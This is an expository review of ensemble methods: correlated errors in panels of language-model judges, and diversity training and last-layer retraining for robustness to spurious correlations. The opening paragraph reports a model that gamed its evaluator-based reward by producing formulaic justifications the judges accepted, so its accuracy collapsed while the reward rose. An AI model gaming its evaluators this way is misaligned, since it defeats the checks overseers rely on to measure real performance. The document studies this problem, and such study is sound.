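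*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) gives an example of such a bias. A language model learned to solve school mathematics problems, and its reward was how confidently one or more evaluators judged its solutions correct. When the model alone evaluated its solutions, accuracy rose and then collapsed while the reward kept rising. Averaging its judgments with those of three models from other families made the reward smoother but did not prevent the collapse, because the model learned to produce formulaic justifications that most of the evaluators accepted. Showing a single evaluator the correct answers to 1% of the problems largely prevented the collapse.

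### Panels of language-model judges

Researchers have also measured shared errors directly, by asking language models to judge which of two answers is better or whether a statement is right. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found that the errors of two judges that differed only in their training seed had a correlation of 0.36 to 0.39. The errors of different models were less correlated, with an average of 0.24, but still far from independent.

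The correlation was higher among the most capable models. On 400 pairs of answers, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 had a mean accuracy of 92% and an error correlation of 0.56, although they come from three companies. Their majority vote was 93.3% accurate. A panel of eleven that included weaker models had a correlation of only 0.19, but its vote was less accurate, at 91.5%. On 300 pairs from a safety dataset the order was reversed. The three strong models averaged 71% and their vote reached only 68.0%, while the mixed panel averaged 67% and its vote reached 71.3%. (The count treats ties as errors, which may account for part of the three-point loss.)

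In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine judges' errors had a mean correlation of 0.39, so averaging them reduced variance only as much as averaging 2.2 independent judges would. All nine were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such item. *SynthAVE* (2026) used a panel of 21 combinations of model and prompt to check product labels. By the same calculation, the panel was equivalent to about 2.6 independent judges, but it still did better than any single judge.

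### Fifteen models on Colombian law

Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, gave 15 language models 305 four-option multiple-choice questions. When models answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Two models picking at random among the three wrong options would match 33% of the time. The difference from chance is smaller if the 87% is the share of failing models that chose the most popular wrong option, because random picking would then give 67% on a question that two models missed and 100% on a question that only one missed.

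A majority vote of all 15 models was 84.3% accurate, almost ten points above their mean of 74.6% but below the best model's 90.5%. Manrique and colleagues conclude that voting does not help, but only four of the models beat the vote. Ensembling D'Amour and colleagues' image classifiers also improved on the typical network but not on the best one.

Manrique and colleagues also report that at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. They take this as a sign that the models collectively know the answers, but it is weak evidence, because if 15 models guessed at random, at least one would be right on 98.7% of the questions.

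Models from the same company did not necessarily give similar answers. The four most accurate models, from four different companies, formed the tightest cluster. Some of this similarity is unavoidable, since two models that are each right 87% of the time must agree on at least 74% of the questions.

### Lower correlation, almost the same shared error

Even when mixing families does reduce error correlation, the number of shared errors may barely change. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied how often two models accept the same false claim. If the models accept false claims at rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, and their errors have correlation $\rho$, both accept a false claim with probability

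$$p_1p_2+\rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

The first term is the shared error that would occur if the two models' errors were independent, and it does not depend on $\rho$. With $p_1=p_2=0.2$, lowering $\rho$ from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces the shared error only from 9.8% to 8.2%. Lowering both error rates to 0.15 while keeping $\rho$ at 0.36 reduces it from 9.8% to 6.8%.

Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 models from five families on five datasets. Their main results come from probes, simple classifiers that use a model's internal activations to predict whether a claim is true, rather than from the models' written answers. With one type of probe, the error correlation was higher within families than across them (0.36 versus 0.26), but the shared error was only slightly higher (9.8% versus 8.9%). With another type, the correlation was also higher within families (0.42 versus 0.35), but the shared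 error was slightly lower (8.4% versus 8.9%).

This is partly because some models that appeared only in mixed pairs were less accurate than average. With those models excluded, the shared error for the second type of probe was 8.4% both within and across families, while the first type still showed a gain of about one point. The shared error of individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so being from the same family was a poor predictor of how many errors two models shared.

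## Training members to use different features

Using different seeds, checkpoints or model families does not guarantee that the members of an ensemble rely on different features. Several methods therefore add a penalty to the training objective for similarity between members. One measures similarity by how the members respond to small changes in their inputs, and two others measure it by the members' predictions on unlabelled images.

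### Penalizing aligned gradients

Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2021), in *Evading the Simplicity Bias*, train a collection of small classifiers on features from one shared network. Let $z_k$ be the features of training example $k$, $g_i(z)$ the score that classifier $i$ gives to its top class, and $L_i$ the classifier's ordinary loss. Training minimizes

$$\sum_i L_i+\lambda\sum_{i\neq j}\sum_k \nabla g_i(z_k)\cdot\nabla g_j(z_k).$$

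The gradient $\nabla g_i$ shows which features affect the score most. If two classifiers both depend on the background, their gradients point the same way and the product is large. If one depends only on the bird and the other only on the background, the gradients are perpendicular and the product is zero.

The ordinary loss makes the classifiers agree on the training examples, so the penalty mainly affects their predictions elsewhere. Near a training example,

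$$g_i(z)\approx g_i(z_k)+(z-z_k)\cdot\nabla g_i(z_k).$$

The first term is about the same for every classifier, but the second differs, and it grows with distance from the example. Pushing the classifiers' weights apart would not guarantee this.

Teney and colleagues tested the method on collages of four small pictures: a handwritten digit, a house number, an item of clothing, and a vehicle or other object. In the training data, each picture alone predicts the label. Each of the four test sets keeps one picture informative and randomizes the other three. All 32 networks trained with different seeds used only the handwritten digit, the simplest of the four, and scored at chance on the other three test sets.

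With the penalty, the best of 32 networks on each test reached 81.8% accuracy on house numbers, 69.2% on clothing and 61.1% on objects. Networks trained on data where only the tested picture was informative reached 89.7%, 77.4% and 68.7%. Each of the 32 networks was typically good at only one of the four tests, and more of them relied on the digit or the clothing than on the harder pictures, so averaging all of them would still favor the simpler features.

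### Disagreeing on unlabelled images

Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, introduced D-BAT, which trains the members one after another. The first member, $h_1$, gets standard training. The second, $h_2$, also has to fit the labelled data, but incurs a penalty for agreeing with the first on a separate set of unlabelled images. For two classes, the penalty on an unlabelled image is

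$$A=-\log\big(p_1(0)\,p_2(1)+p_1(1)\,p_2(0)\big),$$

where $p_m(y)$ is the probability that member $m$ gives to label $y$. The sum inside the logarithm is the probability that two labels drawn independently from the members' predictions differ. If both members give label 1 a probability of 0.9, the penalty is 1.71. If the second gives it 0.1 instead, the penalty falls to 0.20. A weight $\alpha$ sets how much the penalty counts relative to the ordinary loss.

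Suppose that the training set has only waterbirds on water and landbirds on land, and the first member has learned the background. On an unlabelled picture of a waterbird in a forest, it answers "landbird", so the second member, which is trained to disagree with it on unlabelled pictures, has to answer "waterbird". The second member can do this and still fit the training labels by using the bird. Pagliardini and colleagues prove this for two binary features that always match in training and always conflict in the unlabelled data.

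A real network can also satisfy both requirements without learning a different feature. If the unlabelled images look different from the training images, the second member can learn to tell the two sets apart and reverse its answers on the unlabelled ones. Pagliardini and colleagues acknowledge that D-BAT fails when this is easier than learning another feature. Large networks find such solutions more readily, so those networks needed a smaller $\alpha$. Too large an $\alpha$ can also force the second member into errors where the first was right. The D-BAT experiments used values from 1 down to one in a million.

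In one test of D-BAT, each image stacked a digit on a piece of clothing, and both predicted the label in training. Accuracy at predicting the label from the clothing alone rose from 52.9% with standard training to 94.8% with D-BAT. With cars and trucks in place of clothing, accuracy rose from 50.0% to 73.3% when D-BAT used unlabelled images of cars and trucks, but only to 58.0% when it used unlabelled images of other things, such as frogs and cats.

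### Independent heads and a few labels

*Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) introduces DivDis, which trains all the members at once as heads (separate output layers) of a single network with shared features. Like D-BAT, DivDis compares the members' predictions on unlabelled images, but it makes them statistically independent rather than opposite, because a classifier that always contradicts another still depends on the same feature.

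The measure of dependence is the mutual information between the predictions of heads $i$ and $j$,

$$I_{ij}=\sum_{a,b}P(\hat y_i=a,\hat y_j=b)\,\log\frac{P(\hat y_i=a,\hat y_j=b)}{P(\hat y_i=a)\,P(\hat y_j=b)}.$$

If each of two heads answers "waterbird" half the time, $I_{ij}$ is 0.69 when they always agree and also 0.69 when they always disagree. It is zero when each answer from one head leaves the other's equally likely to be either label. A further term, $R_i$, keeps a head's overall mix of answers close to an expected mix, so that no head can become independent by giving every image the same label. The full objective is

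$$\sum_i L_i+\lambda_1\sum_{i\neq j}I_{ij}+\lambda_2\sum_i R_i.$$

After training, DivDis picks one head. It finds the unlabelled images on which the heads differ most, asks a person to label a few of them (16 by default), and keeps the head that classifies the most of these correctly. With two heads and two classes, exactly one head is right about each disputed image. If the better head is right about 90% of those images, labelling one image identifies it 90% of the time, and labelling three identifies it 97% of the time.

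Lee and colleagues tested this on Waterbirds with no minority images in the training set. Worst-group accuracy was 34.8% for a plain ensemble of two networks and 82.4% for DivDis. Their version of Teney and colleagues' method reached 33.4%, but it used only two networks, and Teney and colleagues got their best results with dozens.

The advantage was smaller when the training set contained minority images. On the usual Waterbirds dataset, DivDis reached 85.6%, slightly below the 86.7% of Just Train Twice, a method that trains a second network with extra weight on the first one's errors. On CelebA, DivDis reached only 55.0%, compared with 81.1% for Just Train Twice. For these results, Lee and colleagues chose the training settings by worst-group accuracy. When they used average accuracy instead, DivDis fell only to 81.0% on Waterbirds and stayed at 55.0% on CelebA, while Just Train Twice fell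 to 62.5% and 40.6%.

### Averaging the members or choosing one

If these methods succeed, some members use the core feature and others the shortcut, and the ensemble averages their predictions. Suppose the two classes are landbird and waterbird, and the image shows a waterbird in a forest. One member gives "waterbird" a probability of 5% because of the trees, and another gives it 80% because of the bird's bill. The mean is 42.5%, so the ensemble is wrong even though one member classified the bird correctly from the core feature.

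The table compares averaging the members with choosing one of them. Office-Home has pictures of 65 kinds of everyday object. Models train on product photographs and clip art, and are tested on ordinary photographs. The Camelyon17 task is to detect tumors in tissue samples from a new hospital. The last row gives worst-group accuracy, and the other rows give average accuracy on shifted data.

| Dataset and method | Plain ensemble | Diversified ensemble | Chosen plain member | Chosen diversified member |
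|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased activity photographs, Teney and colleagues | 63.1% | 66.1% | 64.9% | 67.1% |
| PACS, Teney and colleagues | 82.0% | 82.5% | 82.9% | 84.2% |
| Waterbirds, D-BAT | 85.8% | 87.5% | 86.0% | 88.7% |
| Office-Home, D-BAT | 52.0% | 52.7% | 50.4% | 51.1% |
| Camelyon17, D-BAT | 80.9% | 91.9% | 80.3% | 93.1% |
| Waterbirds without minority images, DivDis | 34.8% | – | 36.0% | 82.4% |

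Diversified ensembles beat plain ones in all five rows with figures for both, but a single chosen diversified member did better still in four of them. The exception was Office-Home, which has so many classes that members' different wrong answers can cancel out. Teney and colleagues chose their members by test accuracy, so their figures are what a perfect choice would achieve, while Pagliardini and colleagues used validation accuracy.

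The members must also differ for choosing one to help much. In the last row, both plain networks relied on the background, and using labels to choose the better one raised worst-group accuracy by only 1.2 points over their ensemble.

Teney and colleagues caution that the gain from averaging on the activity photographs does not hold in general. Their penalty leads classifiers to use more complex features, which happened to be useful on that dataset. The images show activities in typical places, such as climbing on rock, so the same labels could have described the places instead. Which meaning was intended cannot be determined from the training data and has to be specified some other way.

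### Dependence on the unlabelled data

*Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (Benoit, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) showed that D-BAT and DivDis need different unlabeled data. Let $r$ be the share of unlabeled images on which the shortcut gives the correct label. If the first member follows the shortcut, a second member that uses the core feature perfectly will agree with it on a share $r$ of these images. D-BAT's penalty is lowest when the two never agree, so it favors the core feature when $r=0$. DivDis favors independent predictions, which agree on half the images when labels are evenly split, so it favors the core feature when $r=\tfrac12$.

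On the stacked digits and vehicles, each method did best at its own value of $r$ and lost up to 30 points of accuracy at other values. Changing the penalty's weight or adding members did not recover the lost accuracy. As $r$ approaches 1, both methods fall to chance, because members that use the core feature and members that use the shortcut then give the same answers.

Both methods used the Waterbirds validation set as unlabelled data. It has equal numbers of land and water backgrounds for each type of bird (LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar, 2023, *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations*), so $r$ is almost exactly one half, which suits DivDis. This may partly explain why DivDis did so well there and why D-BAT's gain was small.

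CelebA's validation and test sets have nearly the same group proportions as its training set. Fewer than 1% of the validation images show blond men, so training on unlabelled images from such a set does little to make the heads separate hair color from gender. This is a likely reason for DivDis's weak result on CelebA. Both methods can use unlabelled images, but someone still has to collect images in which the shortcut often fails.

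### Dependence on the network

Disagreement alone is not enough to make a member use the core feature, because there are many ways to disagree. Suppose two unlabelled images both show waterbirds. One classifier labels only the first a waterbird, another labels only the second, and a third labels neither. Any two of them agree on at most one image, yet none is more than 50% accurate. Benoit and colleagues prove that for $n$ unlabelled images there can be $2n-1$ classifiers that are no better than chance, with each pair agreeing on at most half the images.

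The methods work because a network can learn some of these solutions more easily than others, so their success depends heavily on the architecture and pretraining. When Benoit and colleagues varied both, switching from the best combination to the second best lowered accuracy by 10 to 20 points. They measured worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds without minority images and average accuracy on Office-Home. No combination was best on both datasets, and ImageNet accuracy did not reliably predict which would work.

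Adding members did not close the gap. With the second-best network on Waterbirds, the best D-BAT member had a worst-group accuracy of 57.1% whether there were two members or five, so the later members apparently never improved on the first two. The best DivDis member's accuracy stayed between 48% and 52%. These results assume the best member is always chosen, so selection errors do not explain them.

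Which network works better with D-BAT also depends on the unlabelled data. Benoit and colleagues built two unlabelled sets for the same training data and ran D-BAT on each with a simple fully connected network and a ResNet-18. With one set, the simple network reached 89.2% and the ResNet 56.7%. With the other, the simple network reached 55.4% and the ResNet 77.0%.

### Group labels as a yardstick

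Methods that use group labels show how much accuracy plain ensembling leaves unclaimed. Group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO), which Sagawa and colleagues proposed along with Waterbirds, replaces the average loss with the loss of the worst group,

$$\min_\theta\;\max_g\;\frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i\in g}\ell_i(\theta),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, $n_g$ for the size of group $g$ and $\ell_i$ for the loss on example $i$. In practice, it keeps raising the weight of whichever group currently has the highest loss. It needs a group label for every training image, which means 162,770 labels for CelebA.

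The method in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) needs group labels only for the validation set. It trains a network in the standard way, freezes everything except the last layer, and trains a new last layer on validation images with equal numbers from every group. The smallest group limits this balanced set to 532 images on Waterbirds and 728 on CelebA.

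The method works because standard training already produces the necessary features. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a network on Waterbirds without minority images, and its worst-group accuracy was 38.4%. When they replaced the test backgrounds with plain grey, it rose to 94%, almost the same as for a network trained on balanced data. The network could recognize the birds, but the background had more influence on its predictions. Pretraining on ImageNet helped, but in networks trained from scratch on images of digits stacked with clothing, the last layer's inputs also contained enough information to identify the clothing.

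LaBonte and colleagues tested whether last-layer retraining needs group labels. They balanced the retraining data only by class, with equal numbers of waterbirds and landbirds, or of blond and non-blond people. The table collects the results.

| Method | Group labels needed for training | Worst group, Waterbirds | Worst group, CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training (Kirichenko and colleagues) | None | 74.9% | 46.9% |
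| Group DRO | Training set | 91.4% | 88.9% |
| Last-layer retraining, balanced by group (Kirichenko and colleagues) | Validation set | 92.9% | 88.3% |
| Last-layer retraining, balanced by class (LaBonte and colleagues) | None | 92.6% | 73.7% |

Kirichenko and colleagues retrained the last layer on group-balanced data, which removed 72% of worst-group errors on Waterbirds and 78% on CelebA. It also lowered average accuracy from 98.1% to 94.2% on Waterbirds and from 95.3% to 91.3% on CelebA. In Kenfack and colleagues' experiment, a plain ensemble removed about 11% of worst-group errors on Waterbirds and 7% on CelebA.

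Balancing by class was enough on Waterbirds because the validation images of each class are split evenly between backgrounds. It was far from enough on CelebA, where the validation set has 2,874 blond women and 182 blond men.

LaBonte and colleagues then used disagreement to choose training examples instead of averaging predictions. They compared a fully trained network with an earlier version of itself, requested labels for the images where the two differed most, and fine-tuned the last layer on them. The worst groups made up a larger share of these images than of the whole validation set. Worst-group accuracy on CelebA rose to 83.9%. The method needed as few as 20 requested labels, although choosing its settings required a small set of images with group labels.

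### Prototype classifiers on frozen features

*Diverse Prototypical Ensembles Improve Robustness to Subpopulation Shift* combines last-layer retraining with an ensemble whose members have to differ. The method freezes a network after standard training and replaces its last layer with 15 small classifiers. Each classifier has one prototype per class, a point in the space of features, and gives higher probability to classes whose prototypes are closer. If $f(x)$ is the features of image $x$ and $c_j^{(y)}$ is the prototype of classifier $j$ for class $y$, then

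$$P_j(y\mid x)=\frac{e^{-D(f(x),\,c_j^{(y)})}}{\sum_{k}e^{-D(f(x),\,c_j^{(k)})}},$$

where $D$ is a scaled distance between the two directions. The ensemble averages these probabilities.

The classifiers train one after another on the validation set. To make them differ, each one gets its own random subset of the images, balanced by class or, if group labels are available, by group. A penalty proportional to $|\langle c_i^{(y)},c_j^{(y)}\rangle|$, the absolute value of the inner product between two prototypes of the same class, also pushes each new prototype toward being perpendicular to the earlier ones. Unlike D-BAT and DivDis, the method does not train members to disagree about an image's label.

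The researchers tested it on nine datasets, not all of which involve a spurious correlation. NICO++ and Living17, for instance, are difficult because their test sets contain contexts or kinds of animal that were missing in training. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

| Dataset | Standard training | Prototypes, balanced by class | Prototypes, balanced by group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 77.9% | 94.1% | 94.1% |
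| CelebA | 66.5% | 84.6% | 90.3% |
| CivilComments | 69.4% | 68.9% | 70.8% |
| MultiNLI (sentence pairs) | 66.5% | 70.9% | 75.3% |
| MetaShift (cats and dogs in different settings) | 80.0% | 83.6% | 91.7% |
| CheXpert | 75.6% | 76.8% | 76.0% |
| ImageNetBG (objects on changed backgrounds) | 86.4% | 88.1% | – |
| NICO++ (objects in new contexts) | 33.3% | 50.0% | – |
| Living17 (new kinds of animal) | 53.3% | 63.0% | – |

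The gains were largest on CelebA, NICO++ and Waterbirds, while CivilComments and CheXpert hardly changed. The NICO++ results are exactly one third and one half, with no variation between runs, so its worst group probably has only a handful of test images. Group labels added almost six points on CelebA but made no difference on Waterbirds, as expected given its balanced validation set. Even the version balanced by class still relies partly on group labels, because the researchers chose its settings by worst-group accuracy on validation data.

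### Variety or balanced data

The baseline in the table was not trained on the balanced validation data, so the gains combine the effects of those data and of having varied members. One ablation roughly separates the two effects by changing only the number of prototypes per class. Across Waterbirds, CelebA, MetaShift and CheXpert, going from one to five prototypes raised worst-group accuracy by a relative 2.4% on average, and going to 15 raised it by 3.7%. Using more than 15 did not improve it further.

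If the average of 3.7% held on Waterbirds, a single prototype classifier would have a worst-group accuracy of about 90.7%. About 13 of the 16 points gained would come from retraining one classifier on balanced data, and about three from the ensemble. By the same calculation, 15 of the 18 points gained on CelebA balanced by class would come from the single classifier.

A second ablation kept the data balanced by group and varied how the members differed. When all members trained on the same subset, worst-group accuracy soon stopped rising as more members were added. Giving each member its own subset helped more, and adding the penalty on similar prototypes gave the best results. Variety among members therefore improves on balanced data alone, though it contributes less than the balancing does.

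The contribution may be larger when the data are not balanced by group. On CelebA, with the same frozen network and no group labels, last-layer retraining reached 73.7% and the prototype ensemble reached 81.9%. With group labels, the figures were 86.3% and 87.7%. The two methods also use different kinds of classifier, so variety may not account for the whole difference. LaBonte and colleagues reached 83.9% on CelebA with a single network, so one network can also make up much of the shortfall.

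It is unclear why varied prototypes help. For Waterbirds, the researchers had ChatGPT describe the validation images closest to each prototype, and its descriptions included themes such as gulls standing upright, large birds taking off, and forest songbirds in coastal scenes. So some prototypes may represent birds on unusual backgrounds, but the evidence is only descriptive.

### Ensembles of corrected classifiers

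Conventional ensembles also do well when their members train on balanced data. The paper on the prototype method tested three kinds, trained on the same frozen features, with the data balanced by group for Waterbirds and CelebA. Voting combined a logistic regression, a decision tree and a support vector machine. Bagging combined decision trees trained on random samples, and stacking trained a further classifier on the outputs of the three voting models.

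| Ensemble | Worst group, Waterbirds | Worst group, CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| Voting | 92.1% | 89.6% |
| Bagging | 92.1% | 81.1% |
| Stacking | 93.7% | 85.6% |
| Diverse prototypes | 94.1% | 90.3% |

The prototypes beat the best alternative by half a point on Waterbirds, or about three images of waterbirds on land, and by less than a point on CelebA. Their lead was much larger on Living17, where they reached 63% and voting reached 47%.

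Last-layer retraining already uses a small ensemble. Kirichenko and colleagues train the new layer ten times on different balanced subsets and average the weights, which for a linear layer is the same as averaging the ten classifiers' scores. Averaging as many linear classifiers as there were prototypes gave about the same worst-group accuracy as the original method, so averaging a larger number of similar classifiers on one frozen network adds little.

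Averaging helped somewhat more when the corrected networks had been trained separately. Kenfack and colleagues' ensemble of retrained networks improved on a single one by 3.3 points on Waterbirds and 1.4 on CelebA. Once retraining has reduced the members' shared reliance on the shortcut, a larger share of their remaining errors may differ between seeds. But each member needs its own full network, whereas 15 prototype classifiers share one and take about as long to run as an ordinary last layer.
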